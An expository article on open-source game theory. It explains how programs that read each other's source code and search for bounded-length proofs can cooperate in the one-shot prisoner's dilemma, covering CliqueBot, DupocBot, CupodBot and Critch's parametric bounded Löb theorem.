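# Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between agents that must deduce each other's move within a time limit

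## What changes when the players can read each other's programs?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Game theorists therefore use the game as a standard model of failed cooperation. Since the 1980s, researchers have built a small literature on what happens when the players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before they move. This field is now called open-source game theory. One branch, which draws on mathematical logic, concerns programs that try to prove what the other program will do and must give up at a fixed limit.

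### The game between players who cannot see each other

Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) use the same payoffs. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

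If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is one unit better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Howard regards this as the most powerful of three arguments for defecting. The other two are that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), and that a defector is sure of at least 1 while a cooperator may get nothing. But Critch points out that a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains one unit and reduces the opponent's payoff by two.

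The dominance argument holds Column's move fixed while Row compares the two options. That is reasonable if neither player can see how the other decides, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the result with this condition. Anatol Rapoport questioned the argument in 1966. He suggested that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and make the same choice, so only the outcomes (2, 2) and (1, 1) are open to them, and each should cooperate. Howard found Rapoport's argument unusual and wanted to avoid the debates it raises about free will and backwards causation. He replaced the rational players with programs, which one can prove things about.

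### Submitting a program instead of a move

Howard imagined a tournament in which every contestant receives the opponent's program as data. He credits the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. The obvious way to use this data is to simulate the opponent before choosing a move, but two programs that did this would simulate each other endlessly. Howard therefore added a rule that every program must answer within a specified time or number of steps.

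The formal treatment came with Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. His starting point was John von Neumann's observation that a program has two roles: a computer can execute it as a list of instructions, and a computer can also read it as a file and compare it with other files. Two people each submit a program, the computer runs both, and each program outputs a move. Write U₁(p₁, p₂) for the first player's expected payoff when the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, and U₂(p₁, p₂) for the second player's. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a *program equilibrium* if there is no other program p₁′ with

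U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂),

and likewise no p₂′ that would raise the second player's payoff against p₁. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which people choose programs.

The definition makes sense only if every program outputs a move. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a small language without loops, so every program halts. For richer languages, he requires each program to output a move whatever programs the other players submit.

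Defection is still the better reply to any fixed move. But the players now choose programs, and the opponent's move can depend on which program a player chose, so DefectBot, which defects without reading anything, is no longer always the best choice. Two DefectBots are still in program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program still faces a defector and can get at most 1. Access to source code adds equilibria without removing mutual defection. Tennenholtz showed that a program equilibrium can yield any expected payoffs the players could reach by independent, possibly random, moves, provided each player gets at least the payoff that the opponent cannot prevent that player from getting. With the payoffs above, that minimum is 1.

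### CliqueBot: cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that supports mutual cooperation cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR. It is now usually called CliqueBot, a name from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Several people arrived at it separately. In a note added as his article went to press, Howard reported that R. Preston McAfee had already established the result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein used the same construction in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz proved his first theorem with it.

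Such a program needs its own complete text to compare with the opponent's, but it cannot simply store that text as a constant, because the constant would have to be as long as the whole program that contains it. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that same passage in quotation marks, so one stored copy is enough to check both halves. Howard published a working 37-line version in BASIC, and programmers still use the technique, which they call quining.

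Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching to another program. When both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the comparison fails and the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the deviator gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Howard also worked out a tournament with five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, in which each contestant meets every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 in each of its four games against other CliqueBots and 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots, for a total of 13.

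Howard proposed a program that compares only the subroutines the two players use for this game, in answer to the objection that two identical programs are really one player and so face no dilemma. Two such programs could differ in everything else they do and still cooperate.

CliqueBot's serious weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that behaves identically. If a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the computer ignores it when running the program, but the copy no longer matches the original. The two programs then defect against each other, and each player gets 1. Howard noticed that extra spaces have the same effect, and he foresaw a population split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against nearly identical programs. Critch adds that two programs will defect if one is in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could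 give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program. CliqueBot would still defect against any opponent missing from the list, however reliably that opponent would have cooperated.

### Proofs in place of comparisons

A player cares about the opponent's move, and many different programs make the same move. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore replaces the text comparison with a proof checker, so that comments and coding style no longer matter. The program looks for a proof, based on the opponent's source code, of what the opponent will do.

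Both programs make their deductions in a proof system S, which is Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. In its simplest form, a proof in S is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rule that A, together with "if A then B", gives B. A computer can check mechanically whether a given string of symbols is a proof of a given statement. Statements in S are about numbers, but a number can encode a program's text, and for every computable function S has a formula expressing that input x gives output y. "This opponent cooperates with me" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, whatever programming language the opponent is written in. Critch also requires that S can write a number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does, and that it allows abbreviations, so that a very long number counts only once towards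 the length of a proof in which it recurs.

A proof system is *sound* if it proves only true statements. The claims below about the safety of proof-based agents assume that S is sound. If it were not, S might prove that DefectBot cooperates, and a program relying on that proof would cooperate and receive a payoff of 0.

Logicians write S ⊢ φ to assert, from outside the system S, that S proves the statement φ. They write □φ for the sentence inside S that means "there is a number that encodes a proof of φ". Levine stresses the difference because S can use □φ as a line in its own proofs, whereas S ⊢ φ is a statement people make about S. Proof-searching agents need □φ because, when the opponent's move depends on whether some proof exists, a proof about the opponent has to contain statements about proofs.

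The useful sentence for agents with a deadline is □_k φ, which means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a computer can always determine whether □_k φ is true by checking them all. □φ means that φ has a proof of any length, and a search for one never ends if φ has no proof.

### Length of a proof and time to find it

The number k is the agent's *proof budget*, the maximum length of proof it considers. Researchers in this area use it in place of a time limit. Critch measures length in symbols rather than lines, because even a three-line proof could contain a line too long to fit on any physical computer.

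The limit of k symbols determines which proofs the agent can find, but not how many seconds the search takes. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a program that goes through all strings in alphabetical order and checks each one, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They call this terribly inefficient, and note that a program that happened to try the right string first would finish in a fraction of a second. The length of the shortest proof depends on S and the two programs, while the time needed to find it also depends on the order of the search.

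### DupocBot

With these parts in hand the central agent takes only a few lines. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", runs as follows.

```
DupocBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if s is a proof in S that opponent(DupocBot(k)) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

The expression opponent(DupocBot(k)) is the opponent's move when it receives DupocBot(k)'s source code. DupocBot(k) obtains that code by the same quoting technique as CliqueBot. Critch and colleagues write the agent as DUPOC(k), which Critch called FairBot_k in an earlier paper. They also define its mirror image, CupodBot(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that the opponent defects and, if it finds none, cooperates.

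DupocBot always halts, because it has finitely many strings to check and each check takes finite time. It is also *unexploitable*, the term Barasz and colleagues introduced for an agent that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and because S is sound, the opponent does cooperate. DupocBot's owner may therefore get a payoff of 1, 2 or 3, but not 0.

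DupocBot's move against a simple opponent can depend on its proof budget, k. CooperateBot cooperates without reading anything, but DupocBot(10) defects against it because no proof of that fact fits in ten symbols. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, are more than enough in any reasonable proof language to prove that a program of this kind always returns the same move. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write the proof out by hand. No proof of any length shows that DefectBot cooperates, so DupocBot defects and both get 1. A CliqueBot defects because DupocBot's source code differs from its own, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well.

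DupocBot's opponent can earn at most 2, because earning 3 would require DupocBot to cooperate with a defector, which it never does. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, as they do once k is large enough, neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. Critch words the definition more strictly, requiring that every replacement lower the payoff. The pair fails that condition because an owner who submitted CooperateBot would also get 2. This matters little for stability against defectors, but it means the payoffs give the second player no reason to choose DupocBot over CooperateBot.

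### The agents with no limit

DupocBot descends from an agent that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Unlike DupocBot, FairBot has no limit k on its proof search. A program following this rule would search forever when no proof exists, and so would never reach the instruction to defect. Barasz and colleagues know this, and their formal work defines each agent as a formula of arithmetic with one blank, not as a program. X(Y) is the sentence that results from putting the code number of Y into the blank of X. X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true of the whole numbers, and defects if it is false. A sentence can be false without any machine finishing a search, so "otherwise defect" is well defined for a formula even when no proof exists.

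They chose this setting for convenience. Proofs about algorithms that call on each other are, they write, "difficult and untidy", because one has to keep track of delicate bounds on proof lengths. They call replacing programs with formulas a "bait-and-switch" and defend it by arguing that bounded versions of their tools exist, so with suitable parameters all their theorems would carry over to real algorithms. They sketch one case, FiniteFairBot, which searches the proofs up to a fixed length N and is the same agent as DupocBot.

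Critch's 2016 paper worked out that case in detail. But Critch and colleagues, writing eight years after Barasz and colleagues, call the unbounded agents physically impossible and say it is still unclear to them whether existing results in logic are enough to give bounded versions of all of them. DupocBot has been turned from a formula into a program, but a theorem about another unbounded agent does not by itself show what a program with a time limit would do.

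## What should an agent do when its time runs out without a proof?

If DupocBot(k) checks every string of at most k symbols and finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, it still has to move. Critch and colleagues point out that an agent that has thought for a while without reaching a conclusion takes some action anyway, even if only to delay. The prisoner's dilemma has no move for delaying, so the programmer must choose in advance which move the program makes when its search fails. This move is called the program's *default*.

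A failed search does not show that the opponent will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the absence of a short proof of a statement with a short proof that the statement is false. DupocBot(10) finds no proof of cooperation against either DefectBot or CooperateBot, so the same default move has to serve against both.

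### The case for defecting

Suppose that the opponent's move does not depend on the agent's default, and that the opponent cooperates with probability q. An agent that cooperates by default then expects a payoff of 2q, while one that defects expects 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting yields one unit more for every value of q, which is the dominance argument from the ordinary game applied to the agent's default. The programmer therefore does not need to estimate q, even though a failed search may make the opponent's cooperation seem less likely.

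Defecting by default also makes DupocBot unexploitable, because it then cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound S proves only true statements. This holds for every budget k, including zero, where DupocBot has nothing to check and defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their system is sound instead of assuming it. The whole numbers satisfy all its axioms, and a theory of this kind proves only statements that are true wherever its axioms are true.

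An agent that defects by default can safely cooperate after proving something weaker than "the opponent cooperates", which is what DupocBot tries to prove. Critch and colleagues describe CIMCIC(k) ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which cooperates if it finds a proof that "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, the opponent cooperates". Because S is sound, the proven statement is true, so when CIMCIC(k) cooperates, the opponent does too.

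Defecting by default often hurts the other player. DupocBot(10) defects against CooperateBot, so DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CooperateBot's owner gets 0. Critch and colleagues mention opponents made of "spaghetti code", too tangled for DupocBot to analyse in time, which get no reward for cooperating. This gives other programmers a reason to make their programs' cooperation easy to prove. The default hurts DupocBot's own owner only if the opponent would have cooperated in response to a different default.

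### When cooperating by default would pay

The dominance argument holds q fixed while the default changes, but the opponent receives the agent's source code, including the default. Critch illustrates the difficulty with two DupocBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. No program can print D while DupocBot prints C, because DupocBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate. This holds even though neither computer's output can affect the other's, which makes printing D look like the better choice. Critch concludes that a program whose code is open to its opponent cannot treat its own decision as independent of the opponent's.

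A programmer can take this into account by using two probabilities instead of one. The following calculation does not come from the literature and uses only the payoff table. Consider games in which the agent's search fails under either default. Let p_C be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent's default is C, and p_D the probability that it cooperates if the default is D. The expected payoffs are

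default C: 2p_C + 0(1 − p_C) = 2p_C

default D: 3p_D + 1(1 − p_D) = 1 + 2p_D.

Cooperating by default pays more only if 2p_C > 1 + 2p_D, that is, if

p_C − p_D > 1/2.

If the opponent ignores the default, p_C equals p_D and the condition fails, which is the dominance argument again. The threshold is 1/2 because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by one unit and the opponent's cooperation raises it by two. Duclaux and colleagues use different payoffs in their experiments: 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent's cooperation then raises the agent's payoff by three units, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

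A program that reads the agent's last line and cooperates exactly when that line is "return C" has p_C = 1 and p_D = 0. Against it, an agent earns 2 by cooperating by default and 1 by defecting. But a programmer usually does not know which opponent the agent will meet. If a fraction r of the likely opponents behave like this program and the rest ignore the default, then p_C − p_D = r, so r must be more than half for cooperating by default to be better. Some opponents may instead defect against programs that cooperate by default and cooperate with the others. Each of these offsets one opponent that does the reverse.

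DupocBot itself could be a responsive opponent at some budgets. If an agent cooperates whether or not its search succeeds, there is a fairly short proof that it cooperates, and a DupocBot with a moderate budget could find that proof and cooperate. If that budget were still too small for two DupocBots to cooperate with each other, the DupocBot would defect against an agent that defects by default. In that range of budgets, p_C is 1 and p_D is 0, so cooperating by default is better. With larger budgets, two DupocBots find the proofs they need and neither reaches its default, so the advantage disappears.

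### CupodBot

Changing DupocBot's last line from "return D" to "return C" would make its search pointless, since the program would cooperate whatever it found. It would then behave exactly like CooperateBot. A program that cooperates by default and still makes use of its search has to look for a reason to defect, as CupodBot does:

```
CupodBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
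        if s is a proof in S that opponent(CupodBot(k)) = D:
            return D
    return C
```

The argument from soundness still works, but with the two moves exchanged. CupodBot defects only if it has found a proof that the opponent defects, and by soundness the opponent then does defect. Soundness therefore protects a cooperating opponent from exploitation, but CupodBot's owner can end up with 0. With large budgets, two CupodBots defect against each other and two DupocBots cooperate, although Critch and colleagues report that many readers find CupodBot the nicer program and expect it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

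CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because ten symbols are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. CupodBot(10⁹) finds the proof and defects. But no budget protects CupodBot against every defector, because for any budget there is a defector whose defection has no proof short enough for CupodBot to find.

It is not enough for such an opponent to run for a long time. A program that counts to an enormous number and then defects has a short proof of defection, because S can prove that the counting ends without going through it step by step. The opponent's move has to depend on the result of the long computation. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot that has this property, which they use to show that the failure of a search can be hard to prove. Their idea can be adapted to produce an opponent for CupodBot, called LateDefectBot here:

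```
LateDefectBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if s is a proof in S that LateDefectBot(k)(opponent) = D:
            return C
    return D
```

LateDefectBot looks for a proof that it will itself defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Suppose it is playing against CupodBot(k) and such a proof exists with at most k symbols. LateDefectBot(k) would find the proof and cooperate. But because S is sound, it would also defect, and a program makes only one move. Hence no such proof exists, so LateDefectBot(k) reaches its last line and defects.

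CupodBot(k) searches for a proof of the same statement, "LateDefectBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". The statement is true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer, so CupodBot(k) finds nothing and cooperates. Its owner gets 0 and the other player gets 3.

LateDefectBot(k) checks the same strings as CupodBot(k), so it needs about as much time and would meet the same deadline. If CupodBot's owner gave it a vastly larger budget, it could find a proof of defection that goes through each of LateDefectBot's failed attempts. But the other player can raise LateDefectBot's budget too, by changing just one number in its program. DupocBot doesn't need a larger budget against LateDefectBot. It finds no proof of cooperation, because LateDefectBot doesn't cooperate, so it defects and both players get 1.

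### DupocBot against CupodBot

LateDefectBot exists only to take advantage of CupodBot. CupodBot also loses to DupocBot, which nobody designed for that purpose.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k) for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They listed the question as Open Problem 3. A symmetry argument seems to answer it. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, so they should make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

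But Critch and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. Swapping the two letters in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. Suppose S represents C by 0 and D by 1. Arithmetic treats 0 and 1 differently, so a proof that one program outputs 0 could be shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image outputs 1. One search might then succeed within k symbols while the other fails.

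Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. Their S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the two moves, and the extra axiom

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

This axiom assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to the two moves without specifying which gets which. Another axiom is the same except that c_C and c_D are exchanged. The two are logically equivalent, but if only one were an axiom, a proof might need extra lines to derive the other. Every symbol adds one to the length of a proof.

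The first step of the argument is to show that exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged statement. The axioms of Peano arithmetic do not contain these constants, so they stay the same. The extra axiom becomes its other version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic do not depend on which constant appears in a line, so every step remains valid. The new proof has exactly the same number of symbols, so a statement has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged statement has one.

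Duclaux and colleagues then extend the exchange to programs. Swapping C and D everywhere in DupocBot(k), including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot(k). However, a statement in S refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging two constants does not change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the constants. The expression uses the smaller of the program's code number and its mirror image's, with c_C and c_D filled in for the moves, in one order for the program and in the reverse order for the mirror image. Exchanging the constants then turns the expression for DupocBot(k) into the expression for CupodBot(k).

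The two programs search for proofs of these statements:

- DupocBot(k) tries to prove "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)".
- CupodBot(k) tries to prove "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)".

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns the statement one program tries to prove into the statement the other tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

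Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome for large k, but the argument proves it for every k. Both statements the programs try to prove are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols, however large k is, so giving both programs more time never changes the outcome.

The result settles Open Problem 3 for one concrete proof system. Critch and colleagues posed it for any extension of Peano arithmetic that meets certain efficiency conditions, and exchanging the constants does not necessarily preserve proof length in all of these. The two budgets must also be equal, because exchanging C and D leaves the number k unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorem with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. A reader still has to judge whether the ten definitions behind the formal version describe the programs and S correctly.

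### Confidence without a proof

Levine observes that agents such as DupocBot distinguish only between proving the required statement within the budget and failing to do so. The condition p_C − p_D > 1/2 requires probabilities, which a programmer might want the agent to work out itself.

Standard probability theory does not help an agent that has run out of time. The opponent's move follows from source code the agent already has, so the agent is uncertain only because it has not had time to finish the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difficulty with the digits of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would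 be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. It would likewise already be certain of the opponent's move.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution, an algorithm they call a logical inductor. It assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process keeps proving theorems. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the prices must be set so that no trader who uses an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy and risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits. If the prices repeatedly didn't reflect a pattern that an efficient program could detect, some trader could keep profiting from it. The prices therefore come to reflect such patterns, often long before anyone could calculate the answers. For digits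 far along in π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided those digits are hard to predict.

Levine suggests pricing the statement that the opponent cooperates, and an agent could look up this price when its time ran out. A high price alone would not justify cooperating, however, because defecting gains one unit at every value of q if the opponent ignores the agent's default. The agent would need two prices, one for "the opponent cooperates with the version of this agent that cooperates by default" and one for the same statement about the version that defects by default. It would cooperate only if the first price exceeded the second by more than 50 cents. This rule goes beyond what Garrabrant and colleagues propose, and they stress that their algorithm does not make decisions.

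An agent with a deadline also cannot rely on the prices being accurate by then. The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with what Garrabrant and colleagues call poor convergence bounds. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) promise good learning from experience "given enough time to think". The condition on traders rules out unlimited profits over unlimited time. Prices could satisfy this condition and still be badly wrong every day up to the agent's deadline, because traders can make only a finite profit in finitely many days.

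*Logical Induction* gives an example of how bad such prices could be. A reasoner whose beliefs become consistent only in the limit might assign 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it could run the program. The logical inductor learns to avoid such contradictions, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes.

An opponent with slightly more time could also exploit an agent that acts on prices. Because the agent's calculation stops at its deadline, the opponent can run the same calculation, see which move the agent will make, and defect whenever that move is C, leaving the agent with 0.

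## How can two agents that each wait for a proof both find one?

When a DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as though each search can succeed only after the other has, and both programs will check all their strings, find no proof and defect. Duclaux and colleagues describe this worry as an infinite regress, in which a proof that DupocBot cooperates would have to show that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves, and so on, which could never fit in k symbols.

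Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two DupocBots would do against each other, and none answered correctly at first. They either predicted defection or gave an invalid reason for cooperation, such as that both programs would be better off. Two DupocBots defect if their budget is too small for the relevant proof, but cooperate if it is large enough.

Soundness alone doesn't determine whether the search succeeds, because both outcomes are consistent with it. If the search succeeds, DupocBot cooperates and the proof it found is correct. If the search fails, DupocBot defects, and a sound system should have no proof that it cooperates. Critch points out in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that people may be tempted to conclude that no proof of cooperation can exist, since nothing seems to rule out defection. The answer depends on which statements S can prove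 about its own proofs, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gives that answer.

### Löb's theorem

For any statement φ, Löb's theorem says:

if S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

The arrow means "implies", so the condition is that S proves the sentence "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts S believes this sentence for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, S can prove the sentence only when it can also prove φ.

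Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture in number theory. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows it. A mathematician might still assert that if S proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. If S could prove that assertion, then by Löb's theorem S would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

S cannot prove the sentence "if S proves that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3". A reader of *Intuitive cooperation*, a forum post that explains the theorem informally, objected that he could safely say "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3", because he would never tell anyone that 2 + 2 = 3. A person can say this, but S cannot prove its version. Because 2 + 2 = 3 is false, the sentence is equivalent to "S never proves that 2 + 2 = 3". An inconsistent system proves everything, so if S never proves that 2 + 2 = 3, S is consistent. Proving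 the sentence would therefore let S prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says a consistent system of this kind cannot do. Levine notes that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

FairBot, DupocBot's predecessor with no limit on its proof search, cooperates if any proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a proof, FairBot's rule makes it cooperate, so p is true. S can verify this from FairBot's definition, so S proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem S proves p. S can prove the implication without already having a proof of p because a proof of p makes FairBot cooperate, unlike a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which would not make the hypothesis true.

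The two programs do not have to be identical. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. *Intuitive cooperation* combines "if B has a proof, then A" with "if A has a proof, then B" to get "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B". Löb's theorem then gives a proof that both cooperate.

### Why a limited search needs a different theorem

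This argument does not work for DupocBot(k). Löb's theorem requires S to prove that DupocBot(k) cooperates if there is a proof, of any length, that it does. S can prove this only for proofs of at most k symbols, because a longer proof has no effect on the program. Critch therefore asked whether FairBot's behaviour might result purely from its unlimited resources, just as only an infinite set can have the same size as a proper part of itself.

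Replacing □ with □_k for a single fixed k makes the theorem false. With k = 1,000, for example, S can check every string of up to 1,000 symbols and confirm that none proves 2 + 2 = 3. S therefore proves "if 2 + 2 = 3 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 2 + 2 = 3", because an implication with a false premise is true. But S does not prove 2 + 2 = 3. A theorem for limited searches therefore needs a condition that requires one proof covering every k, and such a proof cannot work by checking strings one at a time.

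Several people told Critch they expected limited agents to behave like FairBot, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. Earlier results by the logician Pavel Pudlák came close, but *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* explains that they did not quite apply, because the agents' code often mentions the length limit on proofs about them. Critch therefore proved a new version, which he calls Parametric Bounded Löb.

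Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose that f grows fast enough and that

S ⊢ for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

Suppose S can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof in S of at most f(k) symbols. Then S can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

### How the proof works

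The proof keeps count of how many symbols each step adds. It relies on three facts, which S can itself prove:

- If "A implies B" has a proof of a symbols and A has a proof of b symbols, then B has a proof of at most a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant.
- A single proof of "for all k, φ(k)" can be turned into a proof of φ(k) for one particular k. The length of the new proof is a constant plus a multiple of log k, because writing k in binary takes about log k symbols.
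- If φ has a proof of n symbols, then the statement "φ has a proof of at most n symbols" has a proof of at most E(n) symbols.

Critch calls E the proof expansion function. It measures how much longer a proof becomes when S has to verify, step by step, that it is a proof. For f to grow fast enough, f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of E(c log k), for every positive constant c.

Critch next chooses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) is eventually much smaller than f(k). He then constructs a statement ψ(k) for which S proves, for all k,

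ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)).

So ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". A statement of arithmetic can refer to itself because it can contain instructions for computing its own code number. CliqueBot uses much the same technique to obtain its own text. Because k remains a variable, the proof of the equivalence has a fixed length, and its version for any particular k has length of order log k.

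Now assume, for the sake of argument, that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Adding the equivalence to this proof gives a proof of

□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k),

which has about g(k) symbols plus a multiple of log k.

The premise of this implication is the assumption just made, that ψ(k) has a short proof. By the third fact, S can prove this premise in at most E(g(k)) symbols. Putting the two proofs together gives a proof of p(k) whose length is at most

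g(k) + E(g(k)) + a multiple of log k.

For large k, this total is less than f(k). So p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and the theorem's condition implies that p(k) is true.

S has now shown that, for all large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This conditional is equivalent to ψ(k), so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of fixed length that does not assume ψ(k) has a short proof. For any particular k, the corresponding proof of ψ(k) has a length of order log k, which is less than g(k) once k is large. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and S can verify this. Since S has already shown that p(k) follows, S proves p(k).

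Suppose, for example, that f(k) = k, E(n) = n and k = 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Critch's suggested formula for g then gives √(k log k), or about 6.6 million symbols. The combined proof of p(k) has about 13 million symbols plus a multiple of 40, which is far less than a trillion. The proof of ψ(k) needs only a constant plus a multiple of 40, and the limit is 6.6 million. This calculation leaves out the constants, which largely determine how large k has to be in practice.

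### Two DupocBots

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) will find one and return C. This follows from the source code for any value of k, so S can prove it for all k at once. The theorem then implies that S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

DupocBot(k) also has to find a proof of at most k symbols. By the second fact above, the general proof yields, for each particular k, a proof of p(k) whose length grows only like log k. For large k, this proof is well under k symbols long, so each program finds one by checking strings on its own, and both cooperate.

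The proof above uses only the fact that DupocBot would cooperate if a short proof of cooperation existed. The self-referring statement ψ(k) turns this conditional fact into a proof without following either agent's search. The regress argument went wrong by assuming that a proof of cooperation has to follow the opponent's search to its end. Both searches failing would be consistent with soundness, but not with what S can prove.

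### Programs that are not copies

So far both programs have had the same text and the same budget. Suppose instead that DupocBot(1,000) plays against DupocBot(n), where n has 2,000 binary digits. The statement that DupocBot(1,000) tries to prove contains n, so even writing it down would exceed DupocBot(1,000)'s budget. Critch solves this by letting an agent search further when its opponent's code is longer. If the code has ℓ symbols, the limit is k + G(ℓ), where G is an increasing function.

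He then defines a broad class of programs that respond to proofs of this length. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if

S ⊢ □_{k+G(ℓ)} [opponent(A_k) = C] → A_k(opponent) = C,

where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. In other words, S can prove that a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation is sufficient to make A_k cooperate.

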